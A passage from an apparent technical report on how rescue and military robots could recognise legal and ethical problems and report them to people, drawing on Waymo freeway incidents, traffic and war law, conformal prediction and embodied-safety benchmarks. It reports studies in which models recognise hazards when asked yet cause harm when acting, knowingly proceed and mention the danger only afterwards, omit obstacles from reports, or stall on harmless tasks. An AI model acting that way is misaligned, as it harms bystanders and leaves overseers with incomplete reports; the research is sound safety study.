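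Most researchers have formalised only part of the traffic code, such as motorway driving or simple junctions. Laws also change at borders. A language model could look up the local rules during a mission, but Manas and colleagues warn that it may invent rules or misread exceptions. They consider it safer for legal experts to write rules in a restricted form of English that software translates predictably into logic. This approach would suit fire brigades, whose closed zones and entry rules are often specific to one incident.

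### Waymo and the closed freeway

In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues argue that engineers can fully control whether an automated vehicle obeys traffic rules, unless other road users break them. This may be true if the vehicle's information is correct. Robotaxis from the American company Waymo showed how important that condition is in November 2026.

On November 5, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from November 11. A DMV spokesperson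 told KQED that the cars' repeatedly entering construction zones with workers and equipment present posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The cars had made similar mistakes before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) documents a June recall of 3,871 vehicles, in which Waymo described six events in Phoenix in April. Its cars had failed to recognise signs closing the ramps and had driven past them into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the report, these cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the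 freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving and planned software that would keep cars out of construction zones and detect when they were already inside one. The November incursion happened after these restrictions and corrections.

Of the two causes, a legal monitor would help less with a failure to recognise the closure, because its data would show the lane as open and the plan would pass every check. The car would also have no reason to ask Waymo's remote staff. If the car does recognise the cones but ranks another hazard higher, its software has the information to notice the conflict. It could report that it is about to enter a closed lane, even if it has to swerve first.

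Better perception could reduce the first kind. One method in the survey by Manas and colleagues uses the rest of the scene to infer objects that the sensors missed, and on recorded driving data its first guess was right 87% of the time. It might infer a construction site from a truck with flashing lights and a row of cones, even if the sensors missed the sign. Another method gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a specified probability. Making the labels for related questions consistent with one another reduced the uncertainty by up to 80%. A robot could cautiously report whenever any label in the set would make its plan unlawful, and smaller sets would then mean fewer false alarms.

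The recall's second remedy, detecting that the car is already inside a construction zone, also makes sense for rescue robots. A robot that missed the tape at the edge of a closed area may still detect measuring equipment, warning signs facing the other way or the absence of other people. It can then stop and report its mistake.

Before it reopens the freeways, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That is strong evidence of overall safety, but it doesn't measure whether the cars recognise a closure, because a fleet can have few crashes and still drive past signs that most people would obey.

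### Laws that already require recognition

Three existing laws come close to requiring what the white paper proposes. None of them places a duty on the machine itself.

| Law | What has to come to notice | Whom the duty binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act | The car could continue only by breaking traffic law | The manufacturer, for the equipment; the vehicle's keeper and a human supervisor, for its operation | In force since July 2021 |
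| EU Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery | An unforeseen or dangerous situation that needs the supervisor | The manufacturer | Sets 20 January 2027 as its date of application |
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions | The target is not military, has special protection, or the expected civilian harm is excessive | States that joined the protocol, and the people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks for them | In force since December 1978 |

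The German law is the closest match. A driverless car must have equipment that brings it to a safe stop by itself if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. The equipment must then propose manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor and supply the data needed to judge them. The supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, for instance, the car could stop and propose crossing the solid line. The manufacturer must declare that the car meets these requirements, and the keeper must make sure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks.

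The act also defines a fallback state, which the white paper does not. The car stops in the safest place it can reach and switches on its hazard lights. It must do the same if the radio link fails, and it must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. Stopping works only where waiting does little harm, so it would not suit the rescue example. The duty covers only traffic law, so a car that could lawfully continue past an injured cyclist would not have to stop under this provision.

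The EU regulation covers autonomous mobile machinery, which works and moves within its area without constant input from an operator. Such machines need a supervisory function through which a person can receive information and alerts remotely. A ground robot for fire brigades would probably fall under the regulation, because the exclusion for military and police machines does not extend to firefighting equipment as such. The required alerts concern safety rather than law or ethics, so a robot could comply by reporting that it is about to tip over, even if it never reports that it is filming in someone's bedroom.

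The regulation also limits the supervisor's actions through this function to stopping the machine, starting it and moving it to a safe position. A supervisor could not use it to tell a robot which casualty to carry first. Engineers who want the supervisor to make that decision would have to provide another mode of control, with its own safety requirements.

Article 57 is the oldest of the three and the least technical. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. An attack must be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The article doesn't specify who must cancel or suspend the attack, so in practice the duty falls on anyone with the power to do so. The United States has not joined the protocol, although it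 accepts many similar rules as customary law.

The phrase "becomes apparent" is hard to apply to machines. If a drone's software classifies a red cross on a roof as background and discards it, the protection may never become apparent to a person. Article 57 doesn't expressly require a component that passes such signs on, but without one the people in charge could hardly show that they had done everything feasible. If people can no longer stop an attack, a report comes too late, and only the machine itself could break off the attack. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022)* includes two definitions that describe such weapons. The Dutch definition from 2017 covers weapons whose attack, "once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention", and China's definition from 2018 also includes the impossibility of stopping the device.

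### Surrender, protection and "excessive" harm

Engineers can write a formula for a safe distance because it is a physical concept and courts have decided many similar cases. Other legal terms are much harder to turn into formulas. The international rules for avoiding collisions at sea require a vessel to act in "ample time" and with regard to good seamanship. Engineers could program a monitor to treat "ample time" as a number of minutes, but the right number would depend on the ships, the visibility and how crowded the water is.

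Surrender is harder still. Article 41 of the protocol forbids attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as well as on people who cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. In each case the person must also refrain from hostile acts and not try to escape. A first attempt at a rule might be

hands raised ∧ no weapon in hand ∧ not moving away ⇒ surrendering

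This can miss real surrenders and detect false ones. A soldier with a broken arm cannot raise both hands, and one who lies still may be wounded, asleep or taking aim. Someone who raises empty hands may be signalling to comrades. A person who walks backwards with raised hands could be surrendering out of fear of the machine or trying to get away. Adding conditions helps with known cases, but the protocol's test is intention, which people can express in any way that others will understand. The meaning of a gesture may depend on what happened a minute earlier or on what a commander broadcast that morning.

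Protected status raises a similar problem, although it comes with official signs. A camera can look for the red cross or red crescent that medical staff wear, but their protection comes from their work, and the emblem only helps others to identify them. A doctor is still protected when mud covers the armband, and wearing one as a disguise does not protect a fighter. Medical units can lose their protection if they are used to harm the enemy, but only after a warning that sets, where appropriate, a "reasonable" time limit. Ten minutes might be reasonable for a patrol with two stretchers but far too short for a hospital with 200 patients, and a formula for setting the limit would have to include every circumstance that could matter.

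The rule on excessive harm also requires weighing expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage against the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attackers expect. These have no common unit, so engineers would have to decide how many civilian lives a bridge is worth. The bridge's military value also depends on the wider plan and can change from one day to the next. The robot's sensors can detect civilians near the bridge, but they can't detect the plan. In civilian law, the phrase "disproportionately great" in section 904 requires the same kind of comparison, though it is much easier to compare a door with a life.

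Taddeo and Blanchard concluded in 2022 that autonomous systems could not analyse their surroundings precisely enough to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets, though they allow that better machines might one day do so. They also describe the objection that letting a machine decide to kill violates the dignity of the person it targets, however accurate the machine is. This objection has less force against software that only alerts a person to a possible surrender.

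Such software can also work with a much simpler rule. It only has to detect that a human should look, not establish that someone is surrendering. Raised hands, a white cloth, a dropped weapon, a motionless body or a medical emblem could each be enough. The protocol supports this caution, because in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. It also protects those who "should be recognized" as unable to fight, so a commander cannot use the machine's failure to detect them as an excuse. The robot would have to hold fire until someone answers the alert, so opponents could learn to trigger alerts to gain time. Many alerts would also be false, and an army that cannot wait would be tempted to raise the threshold.

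A rescue robot can use the same approach with fewer drawbacks by reporting signs such as a lock, a voice behind the door or a hand pushing its gripper away, along with what it plans to do next.

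## Can a system that learns recognise problems nobody listed?

Scores, rules and legal formulas cover situations that someone has foreseen, but unforeseen ones keep arising at disaster sites. Suppose incident command orders a robot to cut a cable sparking near a gas leak, and the same cable powers a patient's ventilator two rooms away. No list is likely to include this case, but anyone who had seen both the cable and the ventilator would stop and call someone.

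Researchers have tried three ways to handle problems that nobody listed. A robot can ask for help whenever it is unsure. It can use a model trained on vast amounts of text and images to judge the scene. Or engineers can limit the robot's learning so that any new behaviour stays within written norms.

### Asking when unsure

The simplest signal is unfamiliarity. A program compares the camera image with the data the robot learned from and raises an alert if they differ too much. Nobody has to describe the problem in advance, but many unfamiliar scenes are harmless, so odd soot patterns could set off an alert on every floor. The program can also miss problems, because many of them look ordinary. The ventilator's cable looks like any other cable, and a casualty on the floor is what a rescue robot has seen most often in training.

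Robot self-assessment goes further and estimates whether the robot will succeed. The robot can simulate its plan many times under slightly different conditions, and if it gets a stretcher through a doorway in only 60 of 100 runs, it has good reason to ask a person. It can also track its progress while it acts, though this is still difficult. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's latest reasoning model for robots correctly identified which fifth of a task a video frame came from 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

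Competence-aware planning, which Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and colleagues described in 2020, turns such estimates into decisions. The robot has several levels of autonomy and learns from operators' approvals and interventions how much independence suits each kind of situation. Its planner weighs the cost of a person's time against the risk of acting alone. In a simplified form, the robot should ask if

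(1 − p) × C > h

where p is the probability that it succeeds alone, C is the cost of a failure and h is the cost of asking. With p = 0.95, C = 100 and h = 10, the left side is 5 and the robot carries on. If a failure could injure someone and engineers have set C to 1,000, the left side is 50 and it asks.

The calculation accounts for moral stakes only through C, which someone has to supply. If nobody has told the robot that pushing a dead body aside is a kind of failure, C does not include it. The calculation also shares a weakness with the white paper's competence score, in that a robot almost certain to succeed hardly ever asks.

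### A worked example of conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a more precise answer to the question of how unsure is too unsure. KnowNo, a method that Allen Ren and colleagues published in 2023, applies it to robots that plan with a language model. It works in four steps:

1. Engineers collect past situations, and people mark the right action in each.
2. For each situation, the language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability. The situation's score is 1 minus the probability of the right action, so a high score means that the model was far off.
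3. The engineers choose how often the right action should be among those the robot considers, for example 90% of the time. With n situations, they sort the scores from low to high and take the one in place 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This score is called q.
4. During a mission, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

With 19 past situations, q is the 18th score, since 0.9 × 20 = 18. If this score is 0.70, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.30. The table applies this rule to three invented situations.

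| Situation | Probabilities | Actions kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has to fetch a first-aid bag, and a tool bag lies next to it | First-aid bag 0.92, tool bag 0.06, neither 0.02 | 1 | Acts alone |
| It has to fetch a stretcher, and there are two identical ones | Left 0.49, right 0.48, neither 0.03 | 2 | Asks |
| Two casualties need carrying and there is room for one | Nearer first 0.91, farther first 0.07, wait 0.02 | 1 | Acts alone |

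The robot asks about the stretchers, where the choice doesn't matter, but decides alone about the casualties. It is confident about the casualties because people had marked "nearer first" as right in earlier situations, when there was time to help both. The probability measures how likely people are to choose an action, not the harm to the person left behind. Engineers could add dilemmas to the past situations and mark "ask incident command" as the right action, but then they would be listing problems again.

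KnowNo allows for unforeseen situations by always including "an option not listed here" in its list of actions. The robot asks a person for help if that option remains plausible, which depends on how the language model interprets the scene.

The 90% guarantee is also weaker than it seems, because it is an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks. If the robot acts alone half the time and all its errors fall into that half, up to 20% of its independent decisions could be wrong. The guarantee requires new situations to be of the same kind as the old ones, which is the assumption most likely to fail at a disaster site.

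Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a robot that has to choose between continuing to watch a target building and helping to evacuate a civilian. The robot may be fully capable of both, so no measure of competence would reveal the problem. Webb and Hunt think it should ideally pass the decision to a human teammate, because they regard interpreting values in morally sensitive situations as a human responsibility.

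### Letting a model judge the scene

Vision-language models answer questions about images in ordinary language. They are trained on a great deal of text about what people consider dangerous or wrong, so in principle they could recognise the ventilator problem without a rule about cables.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, unrelated to DARPA's programme of the same name, was an early large test of this ability. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues describe it in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They started with ordinary pictures from homes and offices. One model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it. The first model then wrote contexts and instructions for the picture. Other questions came from hospital injury reports and from invented dilemmas, some taken from science fiction. The model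 being tested had to classify each instruction as undesirable or not. The best combination of model and written rules agreed with the reference answers 84.3% of the time.

The answers to these questions depend on context. Using a chainsaw on a table leg is fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the dinner table. However, Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of an instruction often reveals the answer without the picture. They therefore added hand-made pairs such as placing paper under an object and placing a finger under it.

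In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested models on the more demanding successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits. On average, the leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time, but the best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate. In 38.6% of the images, even the best model pointed to an object that the robot could not safely handle.

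The models also had to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by less than 0.75 seconds on average. That precision would help a robot that catches a falling child, but a robot that calls a person must recognise the danger many seconds earlier.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which comes closest to the capability called for in the German white paper. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the software that moves the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and requests human intervention when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu found that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restarts it once the area is clear. But detecting a nearby person is a listed problem, and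 much easier than detecting that the person has refused help.

### Recognising danger when asked, and missing it when acting

Two studies from November 2026 tested current models while they controlled simulated robots, and both found that a model's answers do not reliably predict its actions. For *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 dangerous household scenes and 12 harmless ones. In one dangerous scene, the model is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. None of the dangerous tasks can be completed safely, so the model should refuse them. The researchers first asked twelve models whether carrying out each instruction would be risky, then gave the same models control of a robot arm.

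| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger when acting | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| All twelve models | 87.3% | 27.3% | 37.4% |

In the remaining cases, the robot neither refused because of the danger nor caused harm, usually because it couldn't complete the task. When only the image revealed the danger, the models refused 18.2% of the time and caused harm 49.7% of the time. In about half of all harmful runs, the model's notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. This happened in 70.0% of harmful runs with no living being in the scene, such as those with a lit burner or medicine next to food, compared with 15 to 17% of those with a baby or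 a kitten. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings raised the refusal rate to 36.6%.

These results suggest that a robot should not rely on the model that steers it to notice problems while steering. Before each important action, a separate detection component could ask a second model directly whether there is a problem, since the same models do far better when asked directly. However, Chang and colleagues asked these direct questions only about the dangerous scenes, so a model that called every scene risky would have scored 100%. It remains unclear how many false alarms such a component would cause.

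*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) examines when models' actions begin to differ from their words. Its eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks each combine a harmless instruction with a hidden hazard, such as putting "anything that needs to be kept cold" into a fridge for reagents when one of the items is a Salmonella culture. Alt presented every task in six ways, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm, with the same information about the hazard each time. Across six models, unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when models controlled the arm.

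The whole increase came from the three models with freely downloadable weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10% throughout, and Claude Fable 5.2 varied between 11% and 31% with no trend. The GPT models had the opposite problem. On the simulated arm and in its text-only equivalent, they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished. This was partly because they stopped to ask where to pour harmless liquids and partly because the arm failed.

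GPT-6 Astra did much better in Alt's study than in that of Chang and colleagues. One possible reason is that models may be more likely to raise concerns when they can report them to someone. Alt's robot could speak to an operator, whereas the model in the other study could only act, stop or refuse. However, the studies differ in too many ways to single out a cause.

Alt also tested whether the models stood by their objections. When a model declined, a scripted operator insisted up to three times without giving any new information about the hazard. On the arm and in its text-only equivalent, the models gave in 22% of the time, mostly after the first reassurance, though the GPT models never did. In a rescue, an operator who hasn't understood the problem could persuade some robots to drop a correct report with a single reassurance.

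### From hazards to dilemmas and norms

Nearly all these tests concern physical hazards, only one of the five kinds of trouble a detection component may meet. Each of Alt's tasks has one clearly right response by design, which makes scoring possible but excludes dilemmas. A model that refuses to put a knife in a toy box may still fail to recognise the dilemma of having two casualties and one stretcher.

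Researchers have also built tests for social norms, and *AIRIS* (2026) describes three. EgoNormia uses first-person video to test whether a model picks a socially appropriate next action, NormAct tests whether it respects unspoken norms when it plans a task, and SHREC tests whether it recognises a robot's social errors. In *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, Weiner and Korpan (2026) ran an earlier Gemini model for robots on SHREC. It detected errors better than the small general model GPT-4o-mini but did worse on detailed social judgements. They suspect that such models handle visible cues better than a person's inner state. A rescue robot would have to recognise inner states such as consent, panic and shame.

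Pictures can make moral judgement worse. According to *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models given a dilemma as an image were less sensitive to overall consequences and less faithful to moral prohibitions than models given it as text. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026), a study of 394 laboratory scenarios, suggests a partial remedy. Models detected hazards worst from images alone and best from a written list of the objects and their relations. They also improved when they first had to produce such a list from the image.

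A rescue robot could do the same and write "cable leads to ventilator; patient connected to ventilator" before it judges the order to cut the cable. Operators could check this description more easily than a verdict alone. But the laboratory lists were accurate because the researchers had prepared them, and a robot that left the ventilator out of its own list would find nothing wrong with the order.

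Specialised detectors are more reliable but cover fewer problems. *WAtcher* (2026) includes a monitor trained to predict collisions about a second ahead. It missed 5 of 100 hazards and raised 6 false alarms in 200 safe cases. A third of these test cases were hazards, but hazards are much rarer in practice. If 10 of 1,000 planned movements would end in a collision, a monitor with these error rates would catch 9 or 10 of them and raise about 30 false alarms, so about three out of four alerts would be wrong. The more general moral detectors would start from much higher error rates.

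Engineers might also get a warning from the internal states of the model that moves the robot. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. It reports that the models' internal states changed as danger approached, yet their first movements were mostly towards the danger. A separate program could monitor such changes and alert someone. The signal is still crude, since about two-thirds of the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for motion and changes in appearance.

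### Limiting what the robot can learn

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a reward. It may find ways of earning the reward that its designers did not foresee, including harmful ones. A robot that earns points for every room it searches could learn to save time by not calling out to people behind closed doors.

In 2021, Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci and colleagues presented a normative supervisor, which restricts the actions of such a learner. They tested it on a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat ghosts, although eating them earns points. At every step, the supervisor translates the state of the game into facts, applies the norms and their exceptions, and passes on only the permitted actions. The learner then takes the one with the highest estimated value. If no action complies, for instance because ghosts have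 cornered the player, the supervisor selects the least bad one.

A rescue robot should send its report at that last step, as with the test for dilemmas in which every option breaches a norm. The supervisor also keeps its rules separate from what the robot has learned, so people can read and change them without retraining the robot. By itself, however, it recognises only listed problems, so if it had no rule about calling out at doors, it would let the robot drive past them without calling out.

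A rule-based check that overrules the learner could still provide a clue to unlisted problems if engineers counted how often it does so. If a robot suddenly tries to take a forbidden action ten times an hour instead of once, its rewards probably conflict with the norms. The same conflict may also be affecting its behaviour in situations that no rule covers.

Rules in ordinary language can cover more. Sermanet and colleagues gave models written "constitutions", some of which the models had generated from dangerous scenes. In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated an objection that cited a general rule about identifying and addressing potential hazards. A rule that broad could also apply to the ventilator. The researchers improved one constitution by having a model look for cases where the rules gave the wrong answer and then amend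 those rules. This raised agreement with the reference answers from 68.7% to 80.6%.

Short, general rules rely more on the model's own judgement. Sermanet and colleagues found that long, detailed rules worked better when the underlying model was ill-intentioned. It seems sensible to give a robot that reports to people both detailed rules for known cases and a general instruction to report anything else that could seriously harm someone.

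### What further learning does to a detector

A self-learning robot may keep learning after engineers have tested it. Beyerer and co-authors distinguish online learning, in which every new example changes the model immediately, from offline learning, in which developers update the model only after processing a whole dataset. Online learning can make a robot forget what it learned earlier. For example, a robot that spends a week in dusty ruins might get better at finding people under rubble but worse at recognising them through smoke. Developers therefore often prefer offline learning.

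Each change also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If a detector recognises all of 60 problematic test scenes, its true miss rate is probably no higher than about 5%, because a detector with a higher rate would be likely to miss at least one. That conclusion holds only for the tested version. The same applies to q in conformal prediction, which engineers calculated from the old model's probabilities. They would have to repeat the test and recalculate q after every update, which is much easier between missions than during one.

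Learning only from good examples doesn't solve the problem. Chang and colleagues trained three vision-language-action models on harmless versions of their household tasks. Afterwards, the models completed more of the safe tasks but also caused more harm in the dangerous ones. For the most capable model, harm rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. *HazardArena* (2026) calls this effect hazard amplification. A robot that learned how to hand over a knife can also hand one to a baby, and nothing in its training taught it not to. *HazardArena* tested two countermeasures: adding examples of refusals to the training data and using a separate vision-language model to check each task.

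Training a detector on operators' interventions can teach it the operators' mistakes. Suppose a log contains 1,000 situations, 50 of which raised a privacy problem. The operator noticed 20 of these and stepped in. The operator also took over in 30 situations with no privacy problem, for reasons such as impatience with a slow robot. A detector trained on this log would learn to treat every intervention as a sign of a problem and every other situation as harmless. Even if it reproduced the log perfectly, it would miss 30 of the 50 real problems, and 30 of its 50 alerts would be false.

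Beyerer and co-authors warn that not every intervention by remote control succeeds, so they want people to choose the training data after the mission. Such a review would catch clumsy or impatient interventions, which are easy to find in the log. The 30 overlooked problems are harder to find, because they are among 950 situations in which nothing seemed to happen. A reviewer who checked 100 of those at random would come across about three. Reviewers would need time for such checks, and ideally would not be the operators who missed the problems.

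### Whether the robot reports what it notices

A robot can recognise a problem and still not report it in time. In one of Alt's runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to mix a solution from two bottles that turned out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. It wrote in its reasoning that this would release chlorine gas, but decided to pour anyway and mention the gas in its final report, which it did. In 73% of the study's unsafe runs, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted.

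Other models tried to deal with the danger themselves. In 16.3% of the harmful runs that Chang and colleagues analysed, the model identified a danger, tried to work around it and still caused the harm. This happened in 67.6% of the harmful runs by Claude Fable 5.2, the model that refused most often. In one, it took care to stay clear of a baby but placed medicine next to the baby.

Software agents without a body also leave things out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. Overlooking a casualty would be far more serious, and a rescue robot would run different software, but the finding shows that newer models don't necessarily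 report obstacles more reliably and that explicit instructions to report them can help.

Engineers can also have a separate program decide when to report, instead of the model that does the task. The program could read that model's reasoning and plans, hold the next action if they mention a serious hazard, and send the report itself. With the bleach and the acid, it could have stopped the arm before the robot poured. It would not have helped in the 32% of unsafe runs on Alt's arm and its text-only equivalent in which the model never mentioned the hazard. Some developers also don't make their models' reasoning fully visible.

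## Whom should the robot tell, what should it say, and over what channel?

A robot that recognises a problem must report it to someone who can deal with it in time. In the rescue example, a correct report is useless if it goes to a technician who has no say in the rescue, or if it arrives after the smoke has become deadly.

### Choosing the recipient

The operator is the obvious person to tell, because operators are already connected to the robot, know what it can do and can take control at once. But they often lack the authority to decide between casualties, and they may see only the part of the building where one robot is working.

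The operator may also be the source of the problem. In *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, Gros, Tessier and Pichevin propose that the robot give authority to the operator in an ethical conflict, display the relevant information and act as an "ethical handrail" that keeps the decision within the laws of war. They also warn that operators can be tired or stressed, or fail to notice something in plain view. In their scheme, the robot and the operator monitor each other, and either may take over to stop the other from breaking the agreed rules. If an operator insists that a rescue robot cross a closed zone, the robot doesn't have to take over; it can send its report to incident command as well.

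Incident command has the authority to act and an overview of the incident. If it knows that a crew is on the floor below, it can send them for the second casualty, which resolves the dilemma. However, commanders are among the busiest people at a fire and may never have looked at the robot's images. If six robots reported to them directly, they would have to do part of the operators' job. Sending reports through the operator avoids this, but adds a step where a report can get stuck.

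Armies could also involve legal advisers, since Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make them available to commanders. Fire brigades rarely have a lawyer at the scene, and few legal questions in a fire can wait for one. Lawyers are more useful afterwards, for questions such as what the brigade may do with the footage.

The robot can reach people at the scene fastest, because a loudspeaker needs no radio link. They may know things nobody else does, such as that a child is asleep in the next room. But they have no authority over other people's rescue, and someone who hears that a stranger will be rescued first may panic or block the way. The robot should ask them for facts and for consent to move them, and leave decisions about whose rescue takes priority to incident command.

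Outside authorities, such as the police or a data protection office, are independent of the organisation that runs the robot, which matters if that organisation is at fault. They are usually too slow to help during a mission, and automatic reports could do harm. If rescue robots told the police about every cannabis plant they found, some residents would hide from the robots. It is usually better for people to decide afterwards whether to inform an authority. EU data protection law likewise requires the organisation responsible for the data, rather than its equipment, to report a serious breach, generally within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

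For the four cases discussed earlier, this suggests the following division.

| Situation | Who should decide | Whom else the robot should contact |
|---|---|---|
| Two casualties, one stretcher | Incident command | The operator, who may have to steer, and the casualties, who may respond |
| Camera films an undressed casualty | Nobody during the search, if the robot restricts the images automatically | A doctor, if the images show injuries |
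| Locked flat that may contain a victim | Incident command, or an operator with its permission | Anyone inside, by loudspeaker |
| Order to cross a closed zone | Incident command, if the operator knows about the closure and insists | The operator first, who may simply have forgotten it |

Several people can share control of a robot. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes the Reaper drone, which has a pilot, a sensor operator and often a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. None of them needs to understand the whole situation, as long as the group does and its members talk to each other. But the more people share control, the harder it becomes to hold any one of them responsible. A report that goes to four people should therefore name the one who has to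 answer.

### When to go over someone's head

Reporting too early can also be wrong. *Robot Be Good*, a Scientific American article by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, describes a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot has to decide whether to remind them again, accept the refusal or email an overseer, typically a doctor.

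The robot weighs three duties: preventing harm, providing the benefit of the medicine and respecting the patient's autonomy. Beforehand, the overseer enters when the dose is due, how much harm and loss of benefit a missed dose could cause, and how soon each could happen. The robot uses this information to update its scores for the three duties as time passes. It contacts the overseer only once the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

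Suppose, to simplify, that the harm from missing a heart pill rises steadily to its maximum over eight hours, and that the overseer wants to be told when it reaches a quarter of that maximum. The robot would email the overseer after two hours. It would never email about a missed vitamin pill, because missing one does no harm and loses little benefit.

The Andersons' rule for weighing the duties came from a learning program, which derived it from cases in which ethicists had agreed on the right answer. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) reconstructs one such case, in which the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable.

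| Option | Preventing harm | Providing benefit | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the overseer | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The ethicists' answer is not to notify, and simply adding the scores gives the same result, with +1 for not notifying and −1 for notifying. Hooker and Kim object that such scores rest on intuitions, which can shift with morally irrelevant details. They also argue that no fixed score for autonomy works in every case. If framing an innocent manager for fraud brought shareholders 10,000 units of benefit, the autonomy score would have to be −10,001 to rule it out, although −2 was enough in the case of one patient.

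This objection is weaker against a robot that only informs someone, because a report usually harms a person much less than a prison sentence does. In rescue, getting the input is a harder problem. A doctor can tell a robot in advance how soon a missed pill will do harm, but nobody can do this for a fire that hasn't started, so the robot has to estimate the time itself. The Andersons' later designs list warning a person and notifying the overseer as separate actions. A rescue robot could likewise tell a resident who refuses to leave that smoke is coming, and call incident command if the resident still refuses. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied the general approach to a simulated and a real robot in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*.

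### Making people confirm what they are overriding

A report can also make people take responsibility for an order. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan designed a responsibility advisor for this purpose, for use with armed robots that have an ethical governor. Before a mission, operators log in with the date of their last training. They then confirm, one by one, the robot's obligations to use force and any prohibitions that have changed since that training. Finally, they type their names to accept responsibility.

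During the mission, the advisor handles attempts to overrule the governor. If the governor has blocked an attack, two authorised people have to send separate messages in the right order to release the weapon. The screen shows each rule that the attack would break, with an explanation that can include the wording of the law, and the operator has to tick off each one. The system then logs the override and immediately notifies military lawyers and international authorities. One operator can stop an attack that the governor has permitted, and no explanation is necessary.

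This difference makes sense for weapons, because wrongly holding fire is nearly always safer than wrongly firing. Arkin and colleagues even suggest that it may be wise to leave out the first kind of override. In a rescue, a casualty could die while the robot waits for a second confirmation. Fire brigades could use the list of broken rules without requiring the second confirmation, at least where only the robot is at risk.

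Arkin and colleagues had built only part of the advisor. In their test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user preparing two missions, one based on the funeral scene described earlier and one on a helicopter attack in which the crew shot a wounded man. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. The researchers didn't test whether seeing these would change how users acted.

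### Dividing the work between people and machines

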